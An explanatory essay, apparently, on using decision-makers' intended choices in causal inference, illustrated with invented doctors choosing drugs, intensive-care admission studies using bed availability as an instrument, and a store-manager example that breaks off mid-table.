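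The doctors choose between drug 0 and drug 1 for the same illness. A regulator approved both after a randomized trial in which 70% of patients recovered on each. The records leave out each patient's income (S = 0 if low, 1 if high), which doctors guess from things like appearance. They also leave out whether the patient asks for a drug after seeing it advertised (R = 1 if so, 0 if not). Each of the four combinations of S and R accounts for a quarter of patients. Forney and Bareinboim suggest that income and drug requests might be related to recovery because richer patients may eat better, and people who see drug advertisements on a sports channel may get more exercise.

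The two doctors, Ames and Stone, both start from drug 0 for poorer patients and drug 1 for richer ones. Ames switches to the other drug if the patient makes a request, so her rule is X = S XOR R. Stone knows how advertising affects patients and ignores their requests, so her rule is X = S.

| | Low income, no request | Low income, request | High income, no request | High income, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
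| Recovery on drug 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Recovery on drug 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Ames intends | drug 0 | drug 1 | drug 1 | drug 0 |
| Stone intends | drug 0 | drug 0 | drug 1 | drug 1 |

### A doctor whose intentions reveal nothing

Each row of recovery rates averages 0.70, which is what the trial found. Ames's own patients also recover 70% of the time, whichever drug she gives them, because all four cells she picks contain 0.70. Researchers usually look for hidden confounding by comparing ordinary records with a randomized trial. In the casino, the rate was 15% in the records and 30% in the trial, but here it is 70% in both.

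Suppose Ames tries the regret decision criterion. She notes which drug she is about to prescribe, and then tries both drugs on patients of each kind. She intends drug 0 for the poorer patients who made no request and the richer ones who did. On drug 0, 70% of both groups recover. On drug 1, 90% of one group and 50% of the other recover, which averages 70%. Among the patients for whom she intends drug 1, 80% of one group and 60% of the other recover on drug 0, which also averages 70%, and 70% of both groups recover on drug 1. All four intent-specific rates are therefore 70%, and she would conclude that her inclinations are unrelated to how well the drugs work.

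The cancellation happens because Ames's rule groups together patients who respond in opposite ways. The confounding vanishes completely only if the cancellation is exact, which would be very unlikely in a real clinic. But the confounding that remains when the effects nearly cancel is almost as hard to detect. If drug 1 cured 86% instead of 90% of the poorer patients who made no request, its cure rate would be 68% when Ames intended drug 0 and 70% when she intended drug 1. A study would need more than 8,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

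Stone's records do disagree with the trial. Her drug 0 patients recover 75% of the time and her drug 1 patients 60%, so drug 0 looks better. Her intent-specific rates are:

| Chance of recovery | Stone intends drug 0 | Stone intends drug 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient gets drug 0 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Patient gets drug 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Like the gamblers, Stone should do the opposite of what she intends every time. Her average would rise from 67.5% to 72.5%.

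### What the two intentions reveal together

Each of the four kinds of patient produces a different pair of intentions. If both doctors intend drug 0, for example, the patient has a low income and made no request. Someone who knows both intentions can therefore choose the better drug in every column of the first table, which gives an average recovery rate of (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.70) / 4, or 77.5%.

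| Information used to choose the drug | Best average recovery |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Ames's intention | 70% |
| Stone's intention | 72.5% |
| Both intentions | 77.5% |

Drug 1 is better for everyone who made no request, and drug 0 is better for everyone who did. The two doctors disagree exactly when the patient has made a request, so the best policy is to give drug 1 when they agree and drug 0 when they disagree. A receptionist could apply this rule without knowing that requests matter. If the clinic had recorded requests, it could have reached 77.5% without consulting either doctor.

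Ames's intention is useless by itself but adds five percentage points once Stone's is known. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call pieces of information complements when they are worth more together than apart. In their example, a commuter is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Neither temperature nor dew point alone is much help in predicting rain, but rain is likely when the two are close together. The doctors' intentions are also useful because of how they compare with each other.

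An intended decision is only a coarse summary of the hidden factors, because a choice between two drugs can sort patients into at most two groups, and there are four kinds of patient here. How much it reveals depends on the doctor's rule, and responding to more hidden factors doesn't necessarily make a doctor's intentions more informative. For example, Ames's intention is less useful than Stone's, even though she takes account of everything Stone does and more.

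Forney and Bareinboim say that actors have heterogeneous intents if their decision functions differ. They group actors with the same function into an "intent equivalence class", and extend the regret decision criterion to choose the action with the highest expected outcome given the intentions of all the classes.

### A trial that also asks the doctors

With two options, the algebra from the casino example gives each doctor's intent-specific rates without a new experiment. But the joint rates can't be calculated, because only one doctor treats each patient and the records don't include what the other would have done.

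Suppose we have both doctors' records and the trial results, and we know that the four pairs of intentions are equally common. Let t be the recovery rate on drug 0 when both doctors intend drug 0. The averages for Ames and Stone fix the drug 0 recovery rates for the other three pairs at 1.4 − t, 1.5 − t and t − 0.1. Any t from 0.5 to 1 fits the data. For drug 1, the recovery rate when both doctors intend drug 0 could be anything from 0.6 to 1. So we can't tell which drug to give these patients, even though the right choice raises their chance of recovery from 70% to 90%.

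Forney and Bareinboim propose a trial that would settle this. As in any trial, researchers collect each participant's history, assign a drug at random and record the outcome. They also show the participant's information to several doctors, who each say which drug they would prescribe. The doctors don't know the random assignment, the outcome or one another's answers, and their answers don't affect the treatment.

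If we ignore the doctors' answers, the trial gives the ordinary averages. Patients whose assigned drug matches a doctor's intention show how her patients would do if she chose their drug, and the mismatched patients show how they would do if someone overruled her. Sorting patients by several doctors' answers gives the joint rates. With 10,000 participants and our two doctors, there would be four pairs of intentions and two drugs, which makes eight cells of about 1,250 patients each, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

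Because an override leaves the intention unchanged, Forney and Bareinboim say that researchers can collect intentions before or after the trial, and they hope to get more information from finished trials. This seems optimistic, because in their own example doctors judge income partly by looking at the patient and hear the request in person. A doctor reading an old file would learn these facts only if somebody had written them down, and then a statistician could use them directly. Collecting intentions afterward could still work if the file holds material that doctors understand but nobody has turned into data, such as scans or free-text notes, but otherwise the doctors should meet the participants.

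Researchers have already run trials that come close to the design. The Preference Collaborative Review Group's systematic review, *Patients' preferences within randomised trials* (2008), found 17 fully randomized trials that recorded patients' preferences. Foster, Thomas and colleagues also recorded practitioners' preferences in *The relationship between patient and practitioner expectations and preferences and clinical outcomes* (2010). Their trial compared exercise with and without acupuncture for 352 people with knee arthritis. A physiotherapist assessed each patient, telephoned the research centre for the random assignment, and during the call stated any preference for that patient's treatment. The physiotherapists had a preference for 43% of patients, and these preferences did not help explain the outcomes.

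That result is evidence against a large effect in this trial, but it doesn't rule out hidden confounding. Much of the analysis tested whether patients did better when they received the preferred treatment. The same test for Ames would give 70% for both matched and mismatched patients. The trial also had 67 physiotherapists with about five patients each, so pooling them would have obscured any differences between their decision rules. Each patient saw only one physiotherapist, so the trial can't provide joint rates like those for Ames and Stone.

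Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, point out that trials that randomize the same patients repeatedly during treatment also do not normally record which treatment each patient would have received without the assignment. Their example is a study of 630 people with chronic back pain, which randomized treatment twice, three months apart, without recording what the physicians would have recommended. They also prove that for a series of decisions, adding ordinary records to such a trial is no longer enough to find the best policy that uses intentions, even with only two options each time.

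### Testing for hidden confounding

The new trial comes with a test. Some hidden factor affects both the doctors' choices and the outcome if, for at least one drug x and one combination i of intentions,

E[Y_x | I = i] ≠ E[Y_x]

A doctor who only fills in a form has no effect on the patient's recovery, so if patients on the same drug do better or worse depending on what the doctor wrote, something must be influencing both the form and the recovery. With Ames and Stone, patients on drug 1 recover 90% of the time when both doctors intended drug 0, compared with 70% overall, so the test detects confounding that was not visible in Ames's records.

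Recorded factors can produce the same pattern, so researchers have to apply the test among patients with the same recorded characteristics. Otherwise the pattern might only reflect doctors' preference for one drug in older people. The test can also give false alarms by chance. With eight separate comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the probability of at least one false alarm is roughly one in three.

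A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. If the trial had asked only Ames, even a perfectly precise test would have found no sign of confounding. Laurendeau and colleagues use a related criterion, inferring confounding when a policy that uses intentions achieves better outcomes than the best policy without them. This criterion is harder to meet, because intentions can predict outcomes without improving any decision. In that case, only Forney and Bareinboim's test would detect the confounding.

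Neither method identifies the hidden factor. For that, *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking the decision-maker why two patients who look alike in the records received different treatments. This requires no randomization. The paper's mathematical guarantees assume that more of a hidden factor never makes treatment less likely, which is true of Stone's rule but not of Ames's. Asking Ames might still work, because any patient she gave drug 1 differs from any patient she gave drug 0 in exactly one of the two hidden factors. Her answer would therefore always point to a factor that matters, even though she would sometimes say "because he asked" and sometimes "because he didn't". Plečko and colleagues acknowledge that the method will miss cues that doctors can't put into words, and that a factor a doctor names may not be a confounder.

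### Grouping doctors who think alike

Asking more doctors quickly divides the patients into too many groups. Ten doctors choosing between two drugs can produce 1,024 combinations of intentions, and most combinations would have too few patients to learn from. But many of those doctors probably follow similar rules, and a second doctor with exactly the same rule as Stone would add no information beyond Stone's intention.

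Nobody can observe a doctor's decision function directly, so Forney and Bareinboim group doctors by their intended choices. Two doctors belong to the same class if their intended choices for the same patients have a correlation of 1. Real doctors are inconsistent, so in practice a correlation slightly below 1 is enough. Ames and Stone are easy to tell apart because their choices have a correlation of 0.

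How far below 1 to set the cutoff for the correlation depends on the kind of inconsistency. If two doctors follow the same rule but each picks a drug at random for 4% of patients, the correlation between them is about 0.92. If each instead picks the wrong drug for 4% of patients, it is about 0.85. Forney and Bareinboim simulated a trial with 10,000 patients and three doctors who had 4% random error, and a cutoff of 0.9 grouped the doctors correctly. This suggests they used the first kind of error, because with the second kind the same cutoff would have separated doctors who follow the same rule.

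### The simulations

Forney and Bareinboim then simulated a program that advises a practice of ten doctors, each of whom follows either Ames's rule or Stone's with the same 4% error. For each patient, the program receives all ten doctors' intentions, recommends a drug, and learns from the result by Thompson sampling. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, with 10,000 patients in each run. Regret is how many fewer patients recover than if someone who knew every patient's income and request had chosen the drugs.

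| How the program treats the doctors | Data from the earlier trial | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each one separately | none | 153.52 | 49.48 |
| In groups | none | 68.13 | 69.27 |
| In groups | 20 patients chosen at random | 67.28 | 68.26 |
| In groups | 20 patients chosen for usefulness | 46.78 | 52.94 |

Giving everyone the same drug would lose 7.5 recoveries per 100 patients, or 750 in a run. Knowing only Stone's exact intention and always reversing it would lose 500. All four versions lost far fewer, so most of the benefit comes from using both kinds of intention. Forney and Bareinboim compared ways of using intentions and didn't simulate a program that ignores them.

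Grouping cut the regret by more than half. When one doctor slips, the patient can land in a rare combination about which the program has learned little. Grouping lets the program take a vote within each group, so isolated slips rarely matter. But it also made the results less predictable. Luck in patients' recoveries accounts for a standard deviation of about 41, and the grouped version had one of 69, so some runs must have gone much worse than others. Wrong groupings early in a run could explain this.

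Twenty random patients from the trial made no detectable difference, while twenty selected patients reduced the regret by about 20 recoveries. The selection favored patients on whom doctors of the same class agreed, and combinations of intentions that the set didn't yet include. It also favored patients who had recovered on the better drug or failed to recover on the worse one. A sample like this exaggerates the difference between the drugs, but it helps here because the full trial has already shown which drug is better for each combination, and the sample conveys that result.

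Giving the program the results of all 10,000 patients would be simpler. Forney and Bareinboim observe that if the practising doctors belong to classes that the trial covered, its data already contain the best treatment for each combination. The program would only have to work out which doctor belongs to which class. The regret of 46.78 is therefore partly due to starting with twenty patients, and a practice with access to the whole trial should do better. A real practice would also depend on doctors reporting their intentions accurately, which the simulated doctors always did.

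### A second opinion helps on average

Forney and Bareinboim support the use of several intentions with a theorem. It states that the best expected outcome given one class's intention is never higher than the best expected outcome given that intention and another class's as well. As they write it, the inequality applies to every combination of intentions:

max over x of E[Y_x | I₁ = i] ≤ max over x of E[Y_x | I₁ = i, I₂ = j]

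This is true of Ames and Stone, but not in general. Suppose that, given what the first doctor intends, action A succeeds with probability 0.9 if the second doctor intends one thing and 0.1 if she intends the other. Her two intentions are equally likely, and action B succeeds with probability 0.3 either way. Without the second opinion, A is the better choice, with a success rate of 0.5. If the second opinion is the unfavorable one, B becomes the better choice, and the best expected success rate falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

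Their proof shows only a weaker result, that the action that looked best before the second opinion has a success rate no lower than before for at least one of the second doctor's possible answers. This follows because an average can't exceed all of the numbers that go into it. The proof doesn't show that the same is true for every answer.

The correct statement averages over the second doctor's answers:

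max over x of E[Y_x | I₁ = i] ≤ sum over j of P(I₂ = j | I₁ = i) × max over x of E[Y_x | I₁ = i, I₂ = j]

In the example, the right side is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.6, which is more than 0.5. The inequality holds because one can always ignore the second opinion. Chen and Waggoner use an average of this kind to define the value of a piece of information. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published the general theorem that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the theorem's conditions, including that the choice of action doesn't change the probabilities of the possible states of the world. The doctors meet this condition because prescribing a drug doesn't change a patient's income.

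The error doesn't undermine the method, since a clinic cares about its average results, but it matters for what a doctor tells a patient. Suppose a second opinion shows that a patient belongs to a group in which action A works only 10% of the time, and switching to B raises her chances to 30%. If she is told instead that her chances have dropped from 50% to 30%, she might regret asking for the second opinion, even though it helped her.

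Like the guarantee for the gamblers, this one assumes that the clinic already knows the true success rates.

### Doctors who always disagree

Suppose a third doctor, Reed, always intends the opposite of what Stone intends, so he gives drug 1 to poorer patients and drug 0 to richer ones. Their decision functions differ and their choices have a correlation of −1, so both the definition and the grouping rule put them in separate classes.

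Yet anyone who knows Stone's intention can work out Reed's, and vice versa. Chen and Waggoner represent a piece of information by how it divides up the possible situations. Stone's and Reed's intentions both separate poorer patients from richer ones and differ only in which drug goes with which group, so learning Reed's intention after Stone's adds no information.

Putting Stone and Reed in separate groups does little harm if they never make errors, because they then never agree. If they occasionally make errors, they will sometimes seem to agree, and the program has to learn about combinations that contain only a handful of patients. It also cannot use Reed's answers to correct Stone's. For two drugs, the remedy is to ignore the sign of the correlation when grouping doctors, and to reverse the answers of doctors like Reed.

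With three or more drugs, correlation is the wrong measure, because the numbers assigned to the drugs are arbitrary. For example, one doctor might intend drugs 0, 1 and 2 equally often, while a colleague always intends the next drug in the cycle (1 when the first doctor intends 0, 2 when the first intends 1, and 0 when the first intends 2). Each doctor's intention fully determines the other's, but the correlation is only −0.5. A better rule would group doctors whenever each one's intention can be predicted from the other's, however the drugs are numbered.

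There is still good reason to judge Stone and Reed separately. Stone's patients recover 67.5% of the time, while Reed's recover 72.5% of the time, the highest rate anyone can achieve by deciding on income alone. The two doctors' intentions carry the same information, but Reed should follow his and Stone should do the opposite of hers.

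## Admission to intensive care

Real doctors face a choice similar to that of the invented Ames and Stone when they decide whether a patient needs intensive care. In *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024) used hospital records to estimate how many more patients would survive if an algorithm took the doctor's intended decision as one of its inputs. The records show only which patients got a bed, so they relied on occasional bed shortages to learn what would have happened to the patients otherwise.

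### Why the sickest patients make intensive care look bad

When a patient on an ordinary ward in a British hospital gets worse, nurses can call in staff from the intensive care unit, who either admit the patient promptly or wait and see. Harris, Singer and colleagues (2018), in *Impact on mortality of prompt admission to critical care*, studied 12,380 such assessments at 48 hospitals. Only 19% of the patients reached a critical care bed within four hours of the assessment. Of those who did, 36.7% died within 90 days, compared with 28.6% of the other patients.

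Prompt admission looks harmful here because staff admit the sickest patients first. After adjustment for age, infection, vital signs and severity scores, patients admitted promptly survived no better or worse than the others. But Harris and colleagues thought the adjustment was incomplete, because doctors also respond to "end of the bed factors", which they notice by looking at the patient and which no score includes.

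Assessors in the study recorded the level of care they recommended. Among patients with the same recorded measurements, the odds of death were 76% higher for those recommended for full intensive care than for those recommended for ordinary ward care. A doctor's impression therefore affects admission and also predicts survival, so whatever that impression is based on is a hidden confounder. A randomized trial would remove the confounding, but researchers generally consider such a trial unethical.

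### Empty beds as a substitute for a coin

An instrumental variable is a factor that changes which treatment people get, is unrelated to the hidden confounders, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Harris and colleagues used the number of empty critical care beds at the time of the assessment as their instrument.

| Empty beds | None | One | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor recommended critical care | 35.8% | 34.8% | 37.2% |
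| Patient admitted within four hours | 8.8% | 14.5% | 21.2% |
| Patient died within 90 days | 31.6% | 30.8% | 30.0% |

Patients in the three columns were about equally ill when the staff assessed them, as expected if beds fill and empty for reasons unrelated to these patients' illness. From the first column to the last, prompt admissions rise by 12.4 per 100 patients and deaths fall by 1.6 per 100. If bed availability affects deaths only through prompt admission, the additional prompt admissions prevented about 13 deaths per 100.

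This estimate is crude, and the differences in mortality are small enough to be due to chance. With a fuller model, Harris and colleagues estimated that prompt admission lowers 90-day mortality by 7.4 percentage points overall, which was not statistically significant. Among patients recommended for critical care, they estimated a statistically significant reduction of 16.2 points.

A crowded unit might also give worse care, which would violate the condition that bed availability affects patients only through admission. Harris and colleagues reply that crowding inside the unit can't harm the two thirds of patients who never enter it. In *Survivor-complier effects in the presence of selection on treatment*, Kennedy, Harris and Keele (2017) also consider the condition plausible, since beds are counted at the time of assessment and the count would have to contribute directly to a patient's death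 to violate it.

### The superoptimal rule

Let L stand for a patient's recorded characteristics, such as age, sex and a score for organ failure. The usual kind of algorithm picks the action x with the highest E[Y_x | L = l], the average outcome among patients who look the same in the records. Stensrud and colleagues call this the optimal regime. Their "superoptimal" regime also takes the doctor's intended decision i, and picks the action with the highest

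E[Y_x | I = i, L = l]

This is the regret decision criterion, applied separately to each group of patients with the same records. By the argument given for gamblers, it does at least as well as both the optimal regime and the doctors on their own.

For example, suppose a group of patients have the same age, sex and score. To a doctor at the bedside, half of them look moderately ill and half look severely ill. Intensive care helps those who look severely ill, but those who look moderately ill do better without it, perhaps because of infections they would catch there. The unit has free beds half the time.

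| | Looks moderately ill | Looks severely ill |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival in intensive care | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Chance of survival on the ward | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Chance of admission when beds are free | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Chance of admission when the unit is nearly full | 0.20 | 0.60 |

An algorithm that uses only the records must treat all these patients alike. If they all went to intensive care, 77% would survive, and if they all stayed on the ward, 79% would. More data on the same variables would not enable the algorithm to achieve a survival rate above 79%.

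The doctors admit half of the patients, and 70% of those they admit look severely ill. The admitted patients survive 74.2% of the time in intensive care and would survive 72.2% of the time on the ward. The patients whom the doctors keep on the ward survive 85.8% of the time and would survive 79.8% of the time in intensive care. The superoptimal regime therefore follows the doctors' decisions for both groups, and 80% of patients survive.

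In this example the optimal regime does worse than the doctors, even though it makes the best possible use of the records. Doctors who distrust algorithms often say they see things that aren't in the data. Stensrud and colleagues point out that an analyst who assumes there is no hidden confounding has already rejected this claim. Without that assumption, even a perfect trial can't guarantee that the optimal regime does better than the doctors.

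Because there are only two actions, the superoptimal regime gives the doctor one of three instructions for each kind of patient: to follow the optimal regime, to do what she intended, or to do the opposite. An algorithm could also display the best action for each possible intention, so that the doctor can use the advice without disclosing her intention.

Stensrud and colleagues suggest that the third instruction should prompt an investigation. Their example is Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century physician who discovered that so many women died of fever in a prestigious maternity ward because doctors came there from autopsies without washing their hands. The example is imperfect, because if the ward was dangerous for every woman, the best rule was to send nobody there, and that rule doesn't use intentions. But a group of patients for whom doctors reliably choose the worse option would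 still be worth studying.

### Learning the rule from ordinary records

To find the superoptimal regime from records, we need to assume that each recorded action was the intended one, and that patients with each set of recorded characteristics sometimes get each treatment. We also need the average outcome of each action, E[Y_x | L = l]. The subtraction used in the casino example then gives the unobserved average outcomes. With two actions, this requires no more assumptions than estimating how well the optimal regime would perform.

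In the imaginary hospital, empty beds can supply the averages. When beds are free, 44.8% of all patients are admitted and survive. When the unit is nearly full, 29.4% are. The admission rate itself falls from 60% to 40%. So 20 more admissions per 100 patients come with 15.4 more survivors in intensive care, and 15.4 / 20 is 77%, the correct survival rate if everyone went there. The same calculation for the ward gives 15.8 / 20, or 79%. The subtraction is then

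(0.79 − 0.5 × 0.858) / 0.5 = 0.722

which is the ward survival rate of the patients whom the doctors would admit.

The calculation works because a free bed raises the chance of admission by 20 percentage points for both kinds of patient, so the patients admitted only because a bed is free are representative of all patients. Hidden factors may influence both admission and survival, but they must not change how much a free bed raises the chance of admission. Stensrud and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees "homogeneity" assumptions of this kind.

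Sometimes the assumption is unnecessary. Stensrud and colleagues revisit an experiment in Sumatra that offered vitamin A to young children in some of 450 villages, chosen at random. Not every child in those villages took it, and children in the other villages couldn't get it. Earlier work had shown that giving it to all children might change survival by anything from −19.5 to +0.5 percentage points.

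The villages offered the vitamin were chosen at random, so the other villages must have contained the same share of children who would have taken it. Subtracting the survivors among those who would have declined leaves the survival rate of the would-be takers without the vitamin. This gives a single estimate of the benefit for children who took it, 0.32 points. For children who did not take it, the benefit could only be narrowed to a range of −33 to +0.7 points. Most of these children lived in villages that had no supply, so their "intended" treatment reflects where they lived more than what their families wanted.

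### What the case study found

Stensrud and colleagues analysed 13,011 patients from the same British cohort. The recorded characteristics were age, sex and organ-failure score, and the instrument was whether bed occupancy was above or below its median. They learned the rules from 60% of the data and evaluated them on the remaining 40%.

| How the hospital decides | Estimated seven-day survival | 95% confidence interval |
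|---|---|---|
| As it did | 86% | 85–86% |
| Optimal regime | 93% | 40–100% |
| Superoptimal regime | 97% | 77–100% |
| Superoptimal regime that also uses bed occupancy | 98% | 77–100% |

The order of the estimates matches the theory, but the intervals are too wide to confirm it, and the researchers caution against strong conclusions. The estimates are also hard to believe. Raising survival from 86% to 97% would mean preventing nearly four in five early deaths just by changing who gets a bed promptly. In the clinical study, about 4% of all patients died within a week despite prompt admission. If prompt admission had saved every patient who died without it, survival would still have been only 96%. To reach 97%, some of the patients who died after prompt admission would have had to survive by staying on the ward instead.

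The paper also reports that 10,478 patients, or 81%, were admitted promptly. Harris and colleagues found 19%, so the paper seems to have swapped the two groups' labels. The swap would not change the survival estimates, because the calculation treats the two actions symmetrically, but anyone applying the rule would need to know which action is which.

### Why the bed count can improve the rule

The number of empty beds, in the last row of the table, helps to interpret the doctor's decision, although it is unrelated to how ill a patient is and useless for the optimal regime. Stensrud and colleagues imagine a doctor who admits everyone when there is plenty of room and only the severely ill when there isn't. An admission is therefore strong evidence of severe illness on a busy day, but weak evidence on a quiet one.

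With the survival rates from the imaginary hospital, 80% of this doctor's patients survive. The superoptimal regime can't improve on that if it uses only her intention. If it also uses the bed count, it keeps everyone on the ward on quiet days and follows the doctor on busy days, and 81% survive. The drawback is that this policy leaves beds empty when they are plentiful. It would be better to ask her on quiet days whom she would admit if the unit were nearly full. Following those answers every day would raise survival to 83%.

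This doctor also violates the homogeneity assumption, because an empty bed determines whether a moderately ill patient is admitted but has no effect on the decision for a severely ill one. The instrument would then give survival rates of 84% in intensive care and 96% on the ward, which are correct only for the moderately ill. A rule based on these estimates would keep everyone on the ward. Actual survival would be 79% rather than the predicted 96%, which is worse than the doctor achieves alone.

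The real hospitals seem to have behaved somewhat like her. Among patients whom the assessor recommended for critical care, 53% were admitted promptly when at least two beds were empty, compared with 23% when none were. Only 2% of the other patients were admitted promptly, so the number of empty beds could hardly have mattered for them. The recommendation also predicts death, as we saw, but Stensrud and colleagues did not include it among the characteristics they used. Their estimates therefore probably describe the recommended patients much better than the rest. Kennedy and colleagues, who studied the effect of delays in the same cohort, avoided a comparable problem by calculating a range of possible effects instead of a single number.

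The recommendations also make it unclear whose intention the records contain. Stensrud and colleagues treat the realized admission as the intended decision, and propose that a future algorithm should ask the doctor, "would you promptly admit this patient to an ICU?" They assume the answer would match what the doctor would have done. In the cohort, assessors recommended critical care for 37% of patients, and only about half of those were admitted within four hours. When no beds were empty, assessors recommended it almost as often, but prompt admissions fell to 9%.

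If the decision equation describes the assessor, a full unit overrides the assessor's intended admissions, and many realized actions differ from the intended ones. If it describes the whole hospital, the bed count and the assessor's opinion are both inputs. Either definition is legitimate, but an algorithm trained on admissions and then given assessors' opinions would treat many patients as if the hospital had been about to admit them when it wasn't. Using the recorded recommendation as the intention would have been closer to the question the algorithm is meant to address.

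*Optimal regimes with limited resources* (2024), which uses data from the same cohort, emphasizes that patients who arrive at about the same time compete for beds, so it ranks them by priority. The superoptimal regime bases each recommendation on that patient alone and could therefore recommend more admissions than the unit can take.

### Other routes to the same variable

Statisticians had been using intended decisions for decades under other names. In programme evaluation, they often estimate the effect of treatment on the treated, E[Y_1 − Y_0 | X = 1], the average benefit among people who chose the treatment. In the terms used here, it is the difference between two intent-specific outcomes.

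James Robins and colleagues arrived at the idea through interventions that depend on what people would do anyway. For example, a health programme might get everyone who would exercise for less than half an hour a day to do half an hour, and leave everyone else alone. To predict its effect, we need to know how much each person would have exercised without it. That amount is the person's "natural value of treatment", which Stensrud and colleagues define as the value a person would choose if no intervention assigned one.

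The split treatment node of Richardson and Robins is part of a diagram called a single-world intervention graph. *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials* (2019) calls the two halves the "random part" and the "fixed part". Each variable downstream of the fixed part gets a new label, such as Y(1), for its value under the intervention. Each graph shows only one intervention, hence "single-world". Stensrud and colleagues draw the superoptimal regime by adding an arrow from the doctor's natural choice to the treatment the regime assigns.

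Dawid calls his version the intention-to-treat variable, T*. Richardson and Robins explain why he needs it with a story about a food supplement. People who take the supplement have lower cholesterol, but only because of a hidden factor. The manufacturer then pays a company to rig a trial so that it shows the same difference. The treatments people received and their outcomes look just as they would in an honest trial of a supplement that works. T* lets us express how the two cases differ. When the trial gives everyone the same treatment, cholesterol still depends on what people would have taken by choice.

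All of these approaches allow the intended treatment to exist when a person gets a different one, but they mean different things by it.

| Approach | What the intended treatment is when somebody overrides it |
|---|---|
| Structural causal models | The output of the actor's equation, which is the same for that occasion with or without the override |
| Natural value, as a counterfactual | What the person would have chosen if nobody had intervened |
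| Natural value, as an event | Something that happens just before treatment, and that always equals the treatment if nobody intervenes |
| Single-world intervention graphs | A value settled before the intervention, usually the same for each person in either case, though the theory needs only the same distribution |
| Dawid's T* | A variable with the same distribution in every regime, with no comparison of one person across regimes |

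The difference between the counterfactual and event readings matters if an algorithm allocates beds before any doctor has seen the patients. Each patient still has an intended treatment if that means what a doctor would have chosen, but not if it means a decision that a doctor actually made.

Dawid takes a position in between. He describes T* as settled before any treatment is applied, but avoids comparing the same person under two treatments. Richardson and Robins find this position hard to sustain. They argue that if T* is already settled when somebody chooses the regime, it must be the same variable in both regimes, and they see no reason why the outcomes shouldn't also belong to a common model. Their argument seems persuasive for a single patient whose doctor has made up her mind. But the calculations above use only averages over groups, so they don't require settling the dispute.

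### Doctors who know that the algorithm uses their choice

The superoptimal regime uses a doctor's intention as information about the patient, so it can fail if doctors start to decide differently. The optimal regime doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't use intentions. Stensrud and colleagues accept the objection and say they can't guarantee the superoptimal regime's performance if doctors' decisions change in this way.

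They argue that the risk depends on the advice. Doctors have no reason to change if a study finds that they choose well for some kind of patient. But if it finds that they should do the opposite of what they intend, they may well change, and an algorithm that keeps reversing their decisions would then turn good choices into bad ones. The proposed remedy is to ask doctors what they would have intended if they had never seen the results.

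This might work for a few months. After several years, a doctor would have to guess how they used to decide, and a newly qualified colleague would never have practised without knowing the results. Doctors could also answer strategically, as Nora might once she expected the note on her door to reverse her choice. Retraining the algorithm on recent decisions would help with gradual changes, but not with doctors who adapt to each new version.

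Laurendeau and colleagues study a related problem in treatment that involves several decisions. A doctor whom the algorithm can overrule has little incentive to state an intention or even to form one, and her answers may become unreliable if it repeatedly contradicts her. They propose "initiation regimes", which follow the doctor until the first time that overruling her is worthwhile. From then on, the algorithm decides alone, using the patient's records and the intentions she has already stated.

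In one back-pain example, physicians first choose between a drug and supported self-care, and three months later between exercise with manual therapy and a form of psychological therapy. An initiation regime could accept the physician's first choice and overrule the second. If it overruled the first, it would also make the second choice, without using the physician's intention. Initiation regimes include never overruling the physician and letting the algorithm decide from the start, so the best one does at least as well as either. *Modified treatment policies that depend on the sequence of natural treatment values* (2026) concerns the more general case, in which a policy can keep using intentions throughout.

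Initiation regimes avoid asking a doctor for her intention after the algorithm has already overruled her on the same patient, but she can still remember being overruled when the next patient arrives.

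## A store manager whose orders can be overruled

A store manager decides every morning whether to order goods. Her order affects that day's profit and also the next morning's stock, so a system that overrules her has to plan ahead. Bareinboim and colleagues extend intended decisions to repeated choices like hers. In their example, the stock S is either empty (0) or full (1). On day i, the manager orders (X = 1) or doesn't (X = 0), and the store makes a profit of one unit (Y = 1) or none (Y = 0). In the natural regime, the equations are

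S_i = (S_{i−1} OR X_{i−1}) XOR H_{i−1} XOR D_{i−1}

X_i = S_i XOR H_i

Y_i = S_i XOR X_i XOR H_i XOR M_i

H is a hidden confounder that equals 1 on 90% of days. D stands for customer demand and M for market prices, and each equals 1 on 10% of days. All three are drawn anew each day, independently of each other.

Bareinboim and colleagues describe H as human error in stocking and say the store profits if the manager refills it when it is empty and leaves it alone when it is full. According to the equations, that is usually true only when H is 0, which is one day in ten. On the other days, the opposite choice is profitable. It is safer to treat H as an unexplained factor that changes which choice is profitable.

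| Stock | H | Manager intends to | Choice that usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | order | not order |
| Empty | 0 | not order | order |
| Full | 1 | not order | order |
| Full | 0 | order | not order |

The manager is wrong in every row. If we put her decision into the profit equation, S and H each appear twice and cancel, leaving Y = M. She therefore makes a profit on 10% of days.

### What the order reveals

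The intended order is I = S XOR H. Applying XOR with S to both sides gives

H = S XOR I

so anyone who knows the stock and the intended order knows H exactly. If the store is empty and the manager is about to order, H is 1. If it is full and she is about to order, H is 0. The stock alone reveals nothing about H, and the order alone doesn't settle it.

Now let a system set the realized action X after seeing both. Replacing H in the profit equation gives

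Y = X XOR I XOR M

The store makes a profit on 90% of days if the system does the opposite of what the manager intends, and on 10% if it does what she intends. Nobody can do better than 90%, because prices are unpredictable.

A system that ignores the manager can use only the stock. Its best rule is X = S, ordering when the store is full and not when it is empty, which assumes that H is 1. The profit is then H XOR M, which equals 1 on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of days.

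Bareinboim and colleagues multiply each day's profit by 0.9 for every day of delay, then add up the results. A steady profit of p per day therefore has a total value of p / (1 − 0.9), or 10p.

| How the store decides | Average daily profit | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Manager decides | 0.10 | 1.0 |
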